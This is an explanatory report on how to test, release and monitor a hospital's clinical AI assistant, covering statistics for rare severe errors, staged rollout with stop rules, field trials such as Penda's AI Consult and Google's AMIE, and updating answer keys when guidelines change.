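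Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper is about harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to severe errors. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. A clean test of this size is therefore good evidence about fairly common errors but almost none about rare ones.

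Researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures with less testing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a failure more common by reversing the effect of a model's later training, measures how often it then occurs, and uses that to estimate the original rate. Its example is a coding error that a program can detect. A developer might be able to adapt the method to medical errors, but a hospital that only licenses a model usually lacks the necessary access.

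### Several versions of one case

Rewording existing scenarios is a cheap way to get more test results, but they carry less information than new cases. A system that does not know the right advice for a patient will probably get most descriptions of that patient wrong. If each case appears in m versions and the correlation between results on the same case is ρ, the results carry roughly as much information as this number of independent ones:

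effective number = total results ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

NOHARM has 100 cases in 11 versions each, and Wu and colleagues measured correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results from versions of the same case. At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,100 results carry about as much information as 183 independent ones (1,100 ÷ 6). At 0.85, they carry about as much as 116. If a system made no severe errors in all 1,100 results, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.27% on the severe error rate, but the limit based on 183 results is about 1.6%. Wu and colleagues avoided treating the versions as independent by resampling whole cases when they calculated their intervals. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times larger.

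Scenarios can also be related without looking alike. If 20 of the hospital's scenarios depend on the same anticoagulation protocol and the index contains an old copy, the assistant may get all 20 wrong. The answer key records the authoritative document for each entry, so staff can group scenarios by document before calculating the interval.

### Repeated runs of one question

A model can answer the same question differently from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing model tests, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run disagreed with the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three runs.

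Running the 400 scenarios five times produces 2,000 answers, but still to only 400 scenarios. Miller separates the two kinds of variation:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

K is the number of runs, and increasing it reduces only the second term. Suppose the assistant always gets 350 scenarios right, always gets 14 wrong, and gets the other 36 right half the time. Its accuracy is still 92%, with these 95% intervals:

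| Runs of each scenario | Accuracy on these 400 scenarios | Accuracy on similar questions generally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.5 points | ±2.7 points |
| 5 | ±0.7 points | ±2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.2 points |

NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the reference set, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy across the wider range of similar questions. A release decision needs an estimate of generalized accuracy, because clinicians will ask questions that are not in the reference set. Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a software change altered the answers to the reference set.

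The test should use the settings that clinicians will use. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to get steadier results, because this can also change its accuracy.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Wind and colleagues asked models the same radiology questions repeatedly and scored how stable their choices were. When the models had no supporting material, stability averaged 94.9 out of 100 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. Repeating a question therefore helps find unreliable answers but will miss many high-risk errors.

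### Humanity's First Exam

In the invented example, the assistant gets 92% of answers right on a single run, but it would answer only about 351 of the 400 scenarios (88%) correctly five times in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap in 18 models. Its test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The team ran each question six times and estimated from the results how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each version in a family four times.

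| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average for these top five models falls from about 97% to 86%. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got all 16 answers to a question right only 70% of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

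Most of the failing families had errors on only one of the four versions. The hospital group should therefore write several versions of its most dangerous scenarios, even though the extra versions add little to the effective sample size.

These scores do not estimate how consistent a medical assistant would be, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families without images, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% by the stricter measure. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would do so 16 times.

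A model's reasoning setting can also affect its consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1% at a low reasoning setting, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changed. If the hospital group wants to save money by lowering this setting, it should rerun the whole test first.

Drawing on more than 500 test runs of 14 models, Princeton University researchers urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy. For a release decision, the single-try rate is the right measure for predicting how many wrong answers clinicians will receive, while the stricter score is better for finding questions on which two clinicians could get conflicting advice.

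### Four yardsticks for "good enough"

A fixed limit on severe errors addresses the harm the hospital wants to avoid, but it doesn't account for what clinicians would do without the assistant. If their current reference tool leads to severe errors more often than the limit allows, holding the assistant back could harm more patients than releasing it.

An update is most naturally compared with the previous version. Both versions can answer the same scenarios, so Miller recommends analysing the difference on each scenario instead of comparing two totals. Suppose the old version scored 90% and the new one 92%, with 20 old errors corrected and 12 new ones introduced. The gain is 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.8. Treating the results as coming from different scenarios would widen the interval, which would then run from −2.0 to +6.0.

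The group can't conclude from this that the new version is better, but it can rule out a drop of more than a point. It should decide in advance how large a drop it would tolerate, because a small test will often show "no significant difference" even when the new version is worse. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Small losses can add up over several updates, so the group should compare each new version with the first one it released. Experts should read the 12 new errors regardless of the interval.

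It is fairer to compare a model with professionals working without AI than with perfection. Wu and colleagues included physicians who worked this way, with access to the internet and reference works. But models and people can have similar average scores and still make very different errors. In Humanity's First Exam, the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models (a correlation of −0.64). Clinicians may therefore fail to look for mistakes they would never make themselves.

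Every model in NOHARM did better than giving no advice, but that comparison is realistic only for people who have nobody else to ask. The hospital's clinicians have colleagues and reference works, so the group should set a fixed limit on severe errors and also compare each release with the previous version or, for the first release, with the reference tool the clinicians already use.

### A sample release rule

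The group should write its rule before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust the limits to fit them. "Release" here means going ahead with a trial among a limited number of clinicians. The limits and results below are invented, and the ranges are 95% Wilson intervals:

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors in all 400 scenarios | None: release; one: restrict; more: hold back | 1 | Restrict |
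| Errors that could cause moderate or severe harm | Upper end of interval below 5% | 10 of 400 (1.4% to 4.5%) | Release |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | Lower end above 90% | 190 of 200 (91.0% to 97.3%) | Release |
| Accuracy on doctors' questions | Lower end above 80% | 225 of 240 (89.9% to 96.2%) | Release |
| Accuracy on nurses' questions | Lower end above 80% | 85 of 100 (76.7% to 90.7%) | Withhold from nurses |
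| Accuracy on pharmacists' questions | Lower end above 80% | 58 of 60 (88.6% to 99.1%) | Release |
| Languages other than English | No use until tested | Not tested | English only |

In the one severe error, the assistant failed to reduce a drug dose for a patient with kidney failure. The group therefore offers the assistant only to doctors and pharmacists, and has it refer questions about doses in kidney failure to the hospital pharmacy. Once staff think they have fixed the problem, they should test the fix on new scenarios.

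Severe errors need their own limit because they can become more common even as accuracy improves, as happened with the multi-step search that Wind and colleagues tested. Subgroups need their own limits because the overall score of 92% doesn't show the nurses' result. Oladimeji and colleagues advise against relying on models below the frontier in languages in which nobody has tested them, and in the language row the hospital applies this advice to every model.

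*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The rule establishes less when a subgroup is small. Even if the system made no severe errors on the 60 questions from pharmacists, its true rate of severe errors there could be 5%. Setting a separate limit for each subgroup also gives a good system more chances to fail by bad luck. A system with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten unrelated limits would meet all ten only about 60% of the time. The group should set separate limits only for subgroups it would be willing to treat differently.

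### Whether the limits are arbitrary

A critic could object that one severe error restricts the assistant while none would have released it, though the difference may be luck. A limit of two would also be defensible. The group can answer part of this objection by calculating what its rule would do with systems of known quality:

| True severe-error rate on such scenarios | Release | Restrict | Hold back |
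|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 27% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 27% | 6% |

The rule would rarely release a system with a 1% error rate, but it would also restrict or hold back a third of systems with a 0.1% error rate. A hospital that finds this too strict can change the limits and see how many more bad systems the rule would release.

Kaur uses decision theory to set the required strength of evidence. In its simplest form, the group should release the system if

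odds that it is unsafe < cost of delaying an acceptable system ÷ cost of releasing an unsafe one

Suppose "unsafe" means a 1% rate of severe errors, "acceptable" means 0.5%, and the two seem equally likely before the test. By Kaur's formula, 400 cases without a severe error would make the acceptable rate about 7.5 times as likely as the unsafe one. Release would be justified if releasing an unsafe system were less than 7.5 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. One severe error in the 400 cases would lower the ratio to about 3.7, so restricting the assistant is a reasonable response to a single error. If the group considers an unsafe release ten times as bad as a delay, it needs 458 cases without a severe error.

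The cautious upper limit from the rule of three is the wrong number for such a cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately conservative estimates can backfire when people base later decisions on them. After 400 clean cases, the upper limit implies 375 severe errors a month. A Bayesian estimate that initially treats every error rate as equally likely gives about 124, and another common starting assumption gives about 62. The group should therefore use whatever it knows about similar systems and report the whole range of estimates.

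The calculation still depends on a judgement about how bad an unsafe release is compared with a delay. The team that built the assistant should not make that judgement alone, because most of the harm from an unsafe release falls on patients, while the team carries much of the burden of a delay.

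## Trying the system with real users

A system can answer every test scenario correctly and still leave its users misinformed. The writer of a scenario decides which facts matter and includes them in the question, but real users leave facts out or play down a symptom. They also skim long answers, misread them or ignore good advice. Scenario tests check only how the system answers a given question, so the hospital group still has to find out what clinicians ask and what they do with the answers.

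### Good advice that physicians left out

Wu and colleagues studied what physicians do with good advice by asking 101 generalist physicians in the United States to each write management plans for six NOHARM cases. Each physician could use internet search and reference works but no AI for two cases, a chat window connected to GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool for the other two. The order varied between physicians. An automatic grader scored the 606 plans against the same rubrics it used for the models.

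Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gain was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below frontier models working alone. Only 72 of the 101 messaged the supplied assistant, sending an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant.

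Some of these omissions were probably reasonable, given how strictly the grader treated implied actions. Physicians who used AI also scored much higher than those who did not, but they chose whether to use it, so they may have differed in skill or used it on different cases. The comparison between assigned conditions is more reliable, and it is good evidence that access to an assistant improves written plans. It can't show a benefit to patients because the study didn't include any patients.

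The hospital group could put the most important action in the first line of each answer, then check whether clinicians include it more often.

### Emergencies and the wording of the question

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently to seek care. They used 60 scenarios they had written instead of real patients, and gave the tool 16 versions of each. The versions varied the patient's race, gender and access to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms. Three physicians decided the correct level of urgency.

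ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but 52% of its answers to cases classed as emergencies recommended too little urgency. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. The odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times higher when the symptoms were played down, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect.

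According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The test did differ from ordinary use, because its prompts required the tool to choose one of four letters, told it to rely only on the information in the message, and forbade clarifying questions (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*).

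They also found that the 52% was 33 of 64 answers, which came from only four scenarios in 16 versions each. If results on versions of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, those 64 answers would carry about as much information as eight independent ones. On the basic version of each scenario, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for one of the four.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested six general-purpose models, but not ChatGPT Health itself, on the original 60 scenarios. They rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

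| Wording and form of answer | Correct urgency, all 60 scenarios | Too little urgency, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The scores therefore stayed low even with more natural conversation. But all the free-text answers rated as not urgent enough in the emergencies had recommended same-day care. The scale offered only "within 24–48 hours" or "emergency department now", and the judge models chose the first. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. That advice is safe only if the patient does the check and acts on the result, and a test with a single message can't show whether that happens.

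The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in emergencies, and the later study does not give a better one. The result on played-down symptoms is more useful to a deployer. The hospital group could add versions of its scenarios in which a tired doctor calls a worrying sign "probably nothing".

### Stages, entry conditions and stop conditions

The safest way to find such problems is to increase the number of people who can act on the answers gradually. This plan for the hospital assistant is invented, including its limits:

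| Stage | What happens | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The assistant answers 500 questions sent to the pharmacy advice line, and only reviewers see its answers | The test results meet the release rule | Reviewers find two severe errors |
| Supervised use | Twenty clinicians ask 300 questions, and a physician or pharmacist checks each answer before it appears | Staff have explained and fixed any severe error, and accuracy is within five points of the test | The checker blocks a severe error or lets one through |
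| Limited release | Half of the doctors and pharmacists at two sites, chosen at random, use it for three months | Clinicians' decisions match the advice, or they give a reason for departing from it, in 90% of sampled cases | An answer contributes to serious harm, or reviewers find two severe errors in a sample of 500 |
| Wider release | The group adds one site at a time | Clinicians with the assistant make no more severe errors than those without it | Accuracy at the new site falls below the limit |

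"Stop" means staff switch off the assistant for users until they find the cause. Someone outside the team that built it should have the authority to do this. If staff replace the model or rewrite the instructions, they should repeat the earlier stages, at least in shortened form, since the earlier results came from a system that clinicians no longer use.

The limits should match the possible harm. During silent running, a severe error reaches nobody, so the group could finish the 500 questions before stopping and get a better estimate of the error rate. The group has less reason to continue in supervised use, because the checker might miss the next error.

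### Silent running at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the notes a clinician writes during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a safety problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

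Before building this version, Penda's staff audited 100 random cases from an earlier one. They rated none of the advice harmful, but clinicians had used the tool in only about 60% of visits. In the study reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", producing and logging the same alerts without displaying them.

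The silent alerts revealed a problem that a test of the model could not have found. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though clinicians in one group could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found most of them good. They also watched clinicians at work and learned that the system slowed down when many people used it at once, so advice arrived too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

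AI Consult can run silently because it works from notes that clinicians write anyway. The hospital group's assistant only responds to questions, so the invented plan uses questions from the pharmacy advice line. Reviewers can compare each of the assistant's answers with the pharmacist's, but they can't see what the clinician would have asked next or done with the answer. Silent running can therefore measure the assistant's accuracy on real questions, but not its benefit.

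The group should also agree that reviewers will call the clinician if a silent answer reveals a danger to a patient still being treated, even though doing so makes the later comparison less reliable.

### Supervised use in a Boston clinic

AMIE is an experimental chatbot from Google that takes a patient's medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit while a physician watched live. The doctor or nurse practitioner seeing the patient then received the transcript and a summary.

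The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a conversation in any of four situations:

- someone was at immediate risk of harm
- the exchange with AMIE caused the patient significant distress
- the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data before going on.

The supervisors stopped no conversations, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of similar conversations could need stopping. They spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. They also talked to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed, so the study can't show what would have happened without the supervisors.

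Even the 3% limit applies only if all 100 patients used the same system. But after 50 conversations, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become slow. With 50 conversations and no stops, the upper limit for each version is about 6%.

To measure diagnostic accuracy, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patients' records eight weeks later and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and had listed it first for 55 (56%). But the clinicians who saw the patients could read AMIE's list before the visit, and in 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion, the final diagnosis could match it for that reason alone. AMIE scored slightly higher in these 52 cases, although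 the difference was not significant. The hospital group can avoid this problem by having an expert answer a sample of questions before seeing the assistant's reply.

AMIE also wrote management plans, which the team logged but showed to neither patients nor clinicians. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and reading both the full record and AMIE's transcript. A deployer can likewise show users one kind of answer while testing a riskier kind without showing it to them.

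The patients were a selected group, because the clinic had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded known pregnancies, mental health complaints and people without a computer. No patient needed emergency care, so the study provides no evidence on the kind of case in dispute over ChatGPT Health. Two people had to leave partway through because they wanted to discuss an excluded problem rather than the complaint in their record. The hospital group should expect clinicians to raise excluded topics too, since some will start with an adult patient and then ask about a child.

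In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had no chance to look at the transcript or summary AMIE produced before the appointment.

### Limited release and the quality of care

Penda's partial release covered about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Because Penda assigned clinicians to the two groups at random within each clinic, Korom and colleagues could compare them fairly. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. These are the results after the first month:

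| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, and the interval included zero. A deployer that measured only the first few weeks could have concluded that the tool had no effect.

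The raters judged the visits from notes, without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a rater may count a missing detail as an error even if the clinician asked about it. That could be why history-taking improved most. The published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, so their standard was strict. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only a little better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

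Raters still found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits where the tool's final response on treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. Some of the errors in green visits may reflect strict rating, but the tool probably missed others. The hospital group should therefore review answers that raised no concern as well as those that users reported.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) relied less on notes. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians examined the same patients and compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This design can show whether the advice made a plan more accurate for a particular patient, but not which plan would have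 led to a better recovery, because the physicians treated the patients themselves.

The Nigerian design would suit the hospital group's supervised stage. A doctor would write down a decision, read the assistant's answer and revise the decision if necessary, and a specialist who had seen the patient would judge both versions. If the answer was correct but the revised decision was not, the group would know that the problem was how the doctor used the answer.

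### Whether patients did better

Fewer errors in the notes may not make patients healthier. In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group told a follow-up caller that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult again at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

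| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because some clinics supplied far more patients to one group, including one clinic with 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other. The trial's result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

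The trial could easily have missed a benefit. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% requires about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to be similar. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. They found no harm attributable to the tool, but note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

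Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which limits the benefit of better advice. Clinicians also rejected much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

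AI Consult improved the recorded care. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher expert rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as great with the tool. The two Penda studies are good evidence for better notes and fairly good evidence for better decisions, but they don't prove that patients benefit. A hospital group with two trial sites is unlikely to prove this either, so it should use the correctness of decisions as its main measure and avoid claiming that the assistant improves patients' health.

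Both Penda studies randomised clinicians instead of visits, and the hospital group should do the same because clinicians learn from the tool. Over the first study, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. If each clinician had used the tool for only some patients, what they learned would have carried over to the others and hidden part of the effect. Colleagues in the same clinic can still pass on what they learn, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

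### From full checking to samples

A deployer can also reduce human checking in steps. Suppose a hospital tried an AI that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians could review decisions after the fact, and from then on they could check a weekly sample.

If reviewers found no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Between the 100th and 500th patients, a wrong prescription can reach a patient before anyone reviews it. That risk is reasonable for acne, particularly if the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The same schedule would be too risky for advice on reversing an anticoagulant, where one error in 200 could kill patients.

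The hospital should also set an error limit for each step, because reaching a hundredth patient doesn't show that the system performs well. For some patients, physicians should choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, so the hospital can measure how often the two disagree.

Such a pilot can measure how accurate the prescriptions are, but it has no comparison group. If patients' skin improves, the pilot can't show whether they would have done as well with an ordinary appointment. To find out, the organisers would have to randomly assign some patients to see a doctor instead and compare the results.

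## Keeping the answer key in step with revised guidelines

When a medical body revises a guideline, the hospital group has to revise its answer key too, or the test scores will mislead.

Suppose one large revision changes the correct answer to 48 of the hospital group's 400 scenarios. The revision and its effects are invented. Before it, the assistant answered 368 scenarios correctly, or 92%. These were 328 of the 352 scenarios that the revision leaves alone and 40 of the 48 that it changes. Afterwards, the score depends on both the assistant and the key:

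| What the assistant does on those 40 scenarios | Score with the old key | Score with the revised key |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the new advice | 328 (82%) | 368 (92%) |
| Keeps the old advice | 368 (92%) | 328 (82%) |
| Adopts the new advice on 20 of them | 348 (87%) | 348 (87%) |

With the old key, staff would think an up-to-date assistant had become ten points worse, and they might undo the update that corrected it. An assistant that kept giving the old advice would still score 92%, although its true score had dropped to 82%. If the assistant had switched to half of the new advice, correcting the key would change the marks on 40 scenarios but leave the total unchanged.

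### From a new edition to a new key

The group can keep the key current with a fixed routine:

1. List every source behind the answer key and the document index, with its version, its date and the person responsible for it.
2. Check each source for changes on a schedule.
3. Find every entry that a change affects.
4. Have experts rewrite those entries.
5. Save the new entries beside the old ones, each with the dates between which it applied.
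6. Replace the superseded documents in the index, and any instructions that repeat their advice.
7. Run all 400 scenarios again.

The list of sources has to include local protocols as well as national guidelines. The warfarin entry shown earlier cites the group's own anticoagulation protocol, and hospitals usually base such protocols on a national guideline. If the guideline changes and nobody revises the protocol, the protocol's version number stays the same and the entry looks current. Staff should record which guideline each protocol follows and check both for changes.

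Some sources change without a new version number. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. Staff can catch such changes by saving a copy of each page and having a program compare it with the live version every week.

A program can find the changed words, but someone has to decide which of them change the advice. Zeng and colleagues gave this job to GPT-5 when they built ChronoEvo, their set of 1,709 revisions. The model first had to decide whether the later document was a revision at all, because a summary, a commentary or another society's guideline can look like a new edition. It then read both editions and listed the changes, and a separate run checked that:

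- the old edition supports the old recommendation as stated
- the new edition supports the new one
- both recommendations address the same clinical question
- the advice differs
- the difference matters clinically and is more than clearer wording

Of 1,849 candidate changes, 1,709 passed all five checks. The team told the model to leave out doubtful changes, which suits a benchmark. The hospital group should have the model report them, because a missed revision leaves a wrong entry in the answer key, while an expert can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes.

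ChronoEvo also gives an idea of how revisions alter an answer key:

| Kind of change | Number of revisions | What staff usually have to edit |
|---|---|---|
| New recommendation added | 541 | Add a point that the answer must contain |
| Diagnosis, monitoring or procedure | 417 | Rewrite the existing points |
| Dose, schedule or threshold | 268 | Replace the numbers |
| Wider or narrower group of patients | 169 | Check whether the scenario's patient still qualifies |
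| Strength or certainty | 149 | Change the wording that graders accept |
| Recommendation removed or replaced | 148 | Move the old advice to the points to avoid |
| Other | 17 | Depends on the change |

Almost a third of the revisions were additions. In those cases, an old answer may contain nothing false but omit something the new edition calls for, so a grader who looks only for contradictions will pass it.

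Staff can find the affected entries by searching the key for the revised document and section. They should also have a model compare each changed recommendation with all 400 entries, since a new kidney-function threshold in one guideline can affect a scenario filed under another. Experts then settle the new points as they did for the original key. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, 1.4 expert hours per entry, updating the 48 entries would take about 67 hours and cost about $10,000. Until the experts finish, staff should leave those scenarios out of the score and have the assistant warn clinicians that the guideline has changed.

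The new text should replace the old text in the index rather than being added alongside it. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when given superseded text than when given no text. If clinicians need an earlier edition to understand a past decision, staff can keep it in an archive that the assistant searches only when a question names a past date.

The final test should include the 352 unaffected scenarios because a new document can change what the search returns for other questions. For example, a long new guideline might push a short local protocol out of the top results.

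### Old and new entries side by side

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a new guideline on chronic hepatitis B on 29 March 2024, replacing its 2015 edition. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) wrote five cases for which the two editions give different advice. An answer key for a clinic that follows the WHO could have the following pair of entries for one of these cases, where ALT is a liver enzyme whose level rises when the liver is damaged.

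| Field | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Man of 36 with chronic hepatitis B, 3,000 IU/mL of viral DNA in his blood and raised ALT; should he have treatment? | The same |
| Authority | WHO guideline, 2015 | WHO guideline, 2024 |
| Applies | Until 28 March 2024 | From 29 March 2024 |
| Viral DNA threshold | Above 20,000 IU/mL | Above 2,000 IU/mL |
| Correct answer | These results do not meet the threshold | Recommend treatment |

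Graders should use the answer key entry that applied on the day the assistant answered. An answer from 20 March 2024 that followed the 2015 threshold will then stay marked as correct, which matters if someone later asks whether the advice was reasonable at the time.

The group needs a rule for when a revised guideline takes effect, because a hospital may adopt it weeks after publication. One sensible rule is to apply urgent safety changes from the day of publication and all other changes from the day the hospital adopts them. Whatever the rule, the answer key and the document index should change on the same date. Otherwise, the assistant will be marked wrong for following the documents it was given.

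Keeping the old key also helps staff find out why an answer is wrong. They can grade each of the 48 answers against both entries, with results such as these invented ones:

| The answer agrees with | Scenarios | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The new entry only | 36 | Nothing further |
| The old entry only | 5 | Which edition the search supplied |
| Parts of both | 3 | Whether the index still holds both editions |
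| Neither | 4 | The same causes as for any other error |

If the search supplied the new edition of the guideline and the assistant still gave the old advice, staff have to change the assistant's instructions or the model, because replacing documents won't help.

Total scores from before and after a revision are not comparable, because some questions now have different answers. The group can report scores on the 352 unaffected scenarios as a continuous series and those on the 48 affected scenarios separately.

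### Invented and real revisions as test material

A deployer may also want to know in advance how well a model handles revisions. Researchers have tested this with both invented and real revisions.

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes DriftMedQA, a test based on 195 recommendations that were current in February 2025, mainly on HIV and diabetes. The researchers wrote a conflicting "outdated" version of each, for example by raising an age limit or swapping one drug for another. A model turned each current and "outdated" recommendation into 11 patient scenarios, ten of which included a social or psychological factor such as the patient's own diagnosis. Seven models then had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the 4,290 scenarios.

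GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the invented outdated advice. Its average of 65% was the highest of the seven models, but a model that endorsed everything would have averaged 50%. Ministral-8B seems to have rejected most advice of either kind. It rejected 80% of the outdated advice, about twice as much as GPT-4o, but its average was no higher than 60%, so it can't have endorsed more than about 40% of the current advice. A test of outdated advice therefore needs to include current advice too, or a model could score well by rejecting everything.

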